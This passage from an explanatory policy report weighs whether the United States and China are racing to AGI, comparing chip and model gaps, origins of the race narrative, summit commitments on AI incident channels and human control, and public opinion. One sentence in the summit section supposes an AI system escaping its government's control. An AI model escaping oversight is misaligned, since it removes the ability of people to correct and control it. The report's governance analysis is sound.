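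Some valuable technologies have nonetheless faced strict limits. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued* draws on studies of nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a treatment. In each case people refused or hesitated despite a strong incentive to go ahead. But restraint was usually partial, and rivals had less to gain by defecting than they would in a race to AGI. Many countries limited nuclear power, for example, while others kept building reactors, but nobody expected reactors to give a country control of the world.

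Encryption is a less encouraging precedent for a ban. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption software for most of the 1990s, at first classifying it as a munition. But the software was easy to copy, programmers abroad could write their own, and banks and online shops needed it. The government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000. AGI is still far more expensive to develop than encryption software, which makes it easier to control. If it became as cheap to develop and as easy to copy, the nuclear precedents would be much less relevant.

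## Whether the United States and China are racing, and whether they would agree to stop

The Manhattan Project spent more than two years racing a German bomb program that barely existed. People who want to beat China to AGI could be making a similar mistake if China isn't trying to build it or would agree to stop. Whether China is racing doesn't settle whether it would agree to stop. It might be racing and still accept a ban that also bound the United States. Even if it cared little about AGI, it might refuse to let American inspectors into its data centers.

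### What China is trying to build

Several Chinese executives say openly that they want AGI. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have also said they are pursuing AGI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Chinese companies are close enough to the frontier for these ambitions to be credible. *America First*, written after Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, puts Chinese models only months behind the best American ones. It also credits Chinese researchers with several techniques that American companies now rely on.

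The Chinese government's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, partly to boost the economy and cope with an aging population. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Even this may not refer to AGI, because the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI".

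Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a House committee in written testimony that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. He said they want AI to improve factories, hospitals, drug research and government services, and their military and security agencies want it too. In The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026), Chan described China as running several races at once. Chinese companies try to keep pace with American models while also making models cheaper to run, giving them away to win users, and putting AI into robots.

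China also spends much less on AI than the United States. Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. According to the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, public reports suggest that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies. The spending gap is weak evidence of what China wants, since export controls limit what its companies can buy. Stronger evidence is that the government hasn't pooled the country's scarce chips in one project, as it would probably need to do for a serious attempt at AGI.

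Rendall and colleagues conclude that "China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, though they acknowledge they can judge only what China says and does in public. The Soviet Union hid a huge weapons program inside a civilian industry, so China's public plans don't rule out a secret project. But such a project would have to compete for chips with companies that already have too few.

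The public evidence suggests that some Chinese companies want AGI, while the government mainly wants useful AI. This differs from the American picture of China racing to build AGI first, but it is less reassuring than it might seem. A country that stays a few months behind the leader will get AGI soon after the leader does, even if its government never made AGI a goal.

### How far ahead the United States is

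Estimates of the American lead vary widely, partly because people measure different things. After meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, Trump said the lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and added that some people said two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Most specialists think it is shorter.

The gap in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

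The gap in new chips is larger still. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-speed memory for its chips as Huawei does, according to Epoch AI, and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's output of computing power. By 2028 Nvidia's lead in memory should narrow to 11 times, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte should grow to nine times, so its output would still be about 100 times Huawei's.

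| What is compared | American lead | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Best models | 3 to 9 months | Chan, in The New York Times |
| Best models | 3 to 6 months | AI Futures Project |
| Best models | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | Amodei |
| Best models | 12 to 18 months, perhaps 24 | Trump, in CBS News |
| Total computing power | About 5 times | AI Futures Project |
| A leading data center | About 14 times | Epoch AI |
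| Output of new AI chips in 2026 | About 200 times | Calculated from Epoch AI |

The chip figures exaggerate China's weakness because they leave out the chips it already has, buys legally, smuggles in or rents abroad. The figures also show how much China's computing power depends on American export policy. If the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would get an amount of computing power that it could not make itself until at least 2028, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit*. China has ordered few so far, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed to its efforts to build its own chips, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

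A fivefold lead in computing power produces a lead of only a few months in models, partly because both countries divide their chips among many companies. Chinese companies also learn from American models. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused these companies of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from models such as Claude and GPT. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026).

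If much of China's speed comes from copying American work, an American pause would slow China too. The nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months by Scher and colleagues' estimate, or in a year in Gan's model. It would then have only what the Americans had when they stopped, and about a fifth of the Americans' computing power to go further.

That is still too little time for a ban lasting decades, but plenty for ordinary safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that proposed safety laws would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training a model. If American companies could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best, they could still train one about 9.8 times as large. The calculation leaves out delays, such as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants companies to wait between models, and several such delays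 could use up a lead of a few months.

### Who promoted the idea of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Rendall and colleagues, says the idea that China is racing to superintelligence to dominate the world is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". An article in Transformer gives examples from a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with three colleagues, one of whom also wrote the article.

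In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a privacy scandal, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI plan, to support requests ranging from faster data center construction to looser copyright rules.

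Companies did not create the story by themselves. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030, which alarmed officials in Washington. People worried about AGI also helped shape President Biden's restrictions on chip sales. Some of them worked at research centers funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. The foundation has since changed its name and is now Transformer's main funder.

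The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the same people turned a general concern about the misuse of AI into a campaign against one country. It cites Amodei's own warning in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

American companies disagree about what winning the race requires. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips away from China, while Nvidia says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company's position suits its business, so it is sensible to be suspicious of both, although a warning can be true even if the company giving it profits from it.

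Several writers who don't run AI companies think the rivalry is real and dangerous. Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, compares it to the nuclear arms race and calls for similar arms control. The economist Kenneth Rogoff, in *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine*, writes that neither country is willing to slow down and that China has repeatedly closed the gap. Mint's *Anthropic vs. China* argues that the fears about China are real but mixed with AI companies' worries about recovering their investments.

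These writers don't necessarily disagree with Ó hÉigeartaigh about the facts. The United States and China plainly compete over chips, customers, hacking and military power. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American institute, told the Los Angeles Times that each wants to keep the other from cutting it off from vital technology. Two countries can compete this hard without either trying to build a superintelligence. The American case for racing to AGI depends on the narrower claim that China is trying to build one, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

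Rendall and colleagues fear that the wider rivalry could become a race to AGI if Chinese leaders start to believe what American leaders say about it. There is a little evidence that this talk already affects debate in China. The first line of Trump's AI plan, released in July 2025, described a race for "global dominance". According to Transformer, a participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

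### What each government says about slowing down

Trump has fairly consistently refused to slow down, but his account of China's position has changed. Before the September summit, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that the Chinese "want to stop our progress because we're leading".

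By November Trump sounded more open to rules. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he said that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if the rules would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous*). Yet he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), which would presumably include a treaty with foreign inspectors.

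China's government is much friendlier to international rules in principle than the US government is. In November 2025 Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials suggested basing in Shanghai, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The United States had already rejected attempts to regulate AI through international bodies. But Xi proposed shared rules and wider access to AI, which a government can support without wanting anyone to stop developing it.

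China's Foreign Ministry and the Global Times both criticized Amodei's call for pacing. The ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Lee asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also kept limiting China's access to computing power.

Each government thus has reason to suspect that the other would use a slowdown to gain an advantage. To Washington, a pause looks like a way to help China catch up, while to Beijing it looks like a way to keep China behind permanently. An agreement that froze both sides at their current levels would confirm the Chinese suspicion, and one that let China catch up first would confirm the American one.

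Because China focuses on practical uses of AI and its leaders don't seem to be counting on superintelligence, a ban on superintelligence would be easier for it to accept. China could also enforce a ban at home. It already requires companies to register their models in advance, and its regulators have cracked down on powerful internet companies before.

However, the limits on research and chip design in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require China to give up far more than that. Efficient training is one of the things Chinese companies do best and need most while they are short of chips, and China is trying to develop better chips of its own. A narrower agreement would be easier for Beijing to sign but might not last.

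### What the two summits put in writing

Trump and Xi's September summit in Washington produced two written commitments on AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House announcement of a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both in its own account, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

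*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Bessent said on November 10 he expected the two countries to share their methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026). Those details matter because a government whose AI had escaped might hesitate to tell its rival, especially if the warning revealed how capable the AI was.

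Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. VOA found no mention of this in the written statements released after the talks. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" without explaining them. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

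In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments said so in their written accounts. The later promise Bessent described covers many more decisions, but without a text, either side could deny it or interpret it differently.

As far as is known, neither summit set a limit on how capable an AI system either country may build. The talks have addressed the second of the four levels in Amodei's plan for an agreement with China, testing before release, but only as an exchange of methods. Nobody has announced negotiations on a speed limit for self-improving AI, let alone a halt.

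Small agreements can still lead to larger ones. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the nuclear test ban. But they had been negotiating over nuclear testing for years, and the Cuban missile crisis had recently frightened both governments.

The United States also kept tightening its chip restrictions while the talks went on. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centers abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that China's account of the meeting didn't mention chips, and that Trump suggested selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better ones exist. One analyst CNA interviewed thought the Democrats' midterm victory had left Trump less able to keep his promises. Trump and Xi both plan to attend the G20 summit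 in Florida in December 2026, which gives them another chance to reach a written agreement.

### What the public wants

Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* argues that politicians and executives talk about China to justify a technology that is unpopular with Americans. It cites a March 2026 Pew survey in which half said they were more concerned than excited about AI's use in daily life, and a Gallup poll in which 71 percent opposed building AI data centers in their area. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that fall, which it also cites, about three in four thought AI companies weren't doing enough to prevent serious harm.

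People can distrust AI companies without wanting to ban superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute asked more directly in 2025 and found that 64 percent of American adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for such a ban, and people might answer differently if the question mentioned that China could continue development.

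Nobody seems to have published a comparable poll of the Chinese public. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. That gap is too large to dismiss, even though online surveys in China tend to reach people who are richer and more urban than average, and some respondents may hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes.

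Chan told The New York Times that the main worry in China is falling behind. Around 17 percent of young people there are unemployed, and many fear they will lose out to others who use AI better. Policymakers in Beijing have also begun to discuss the jobs that AI might destroy. If those losses became severe, the Communist Party would have its own reason to slow some uses of AI, but it could do that without limiting research or signing an agreement with the United States.
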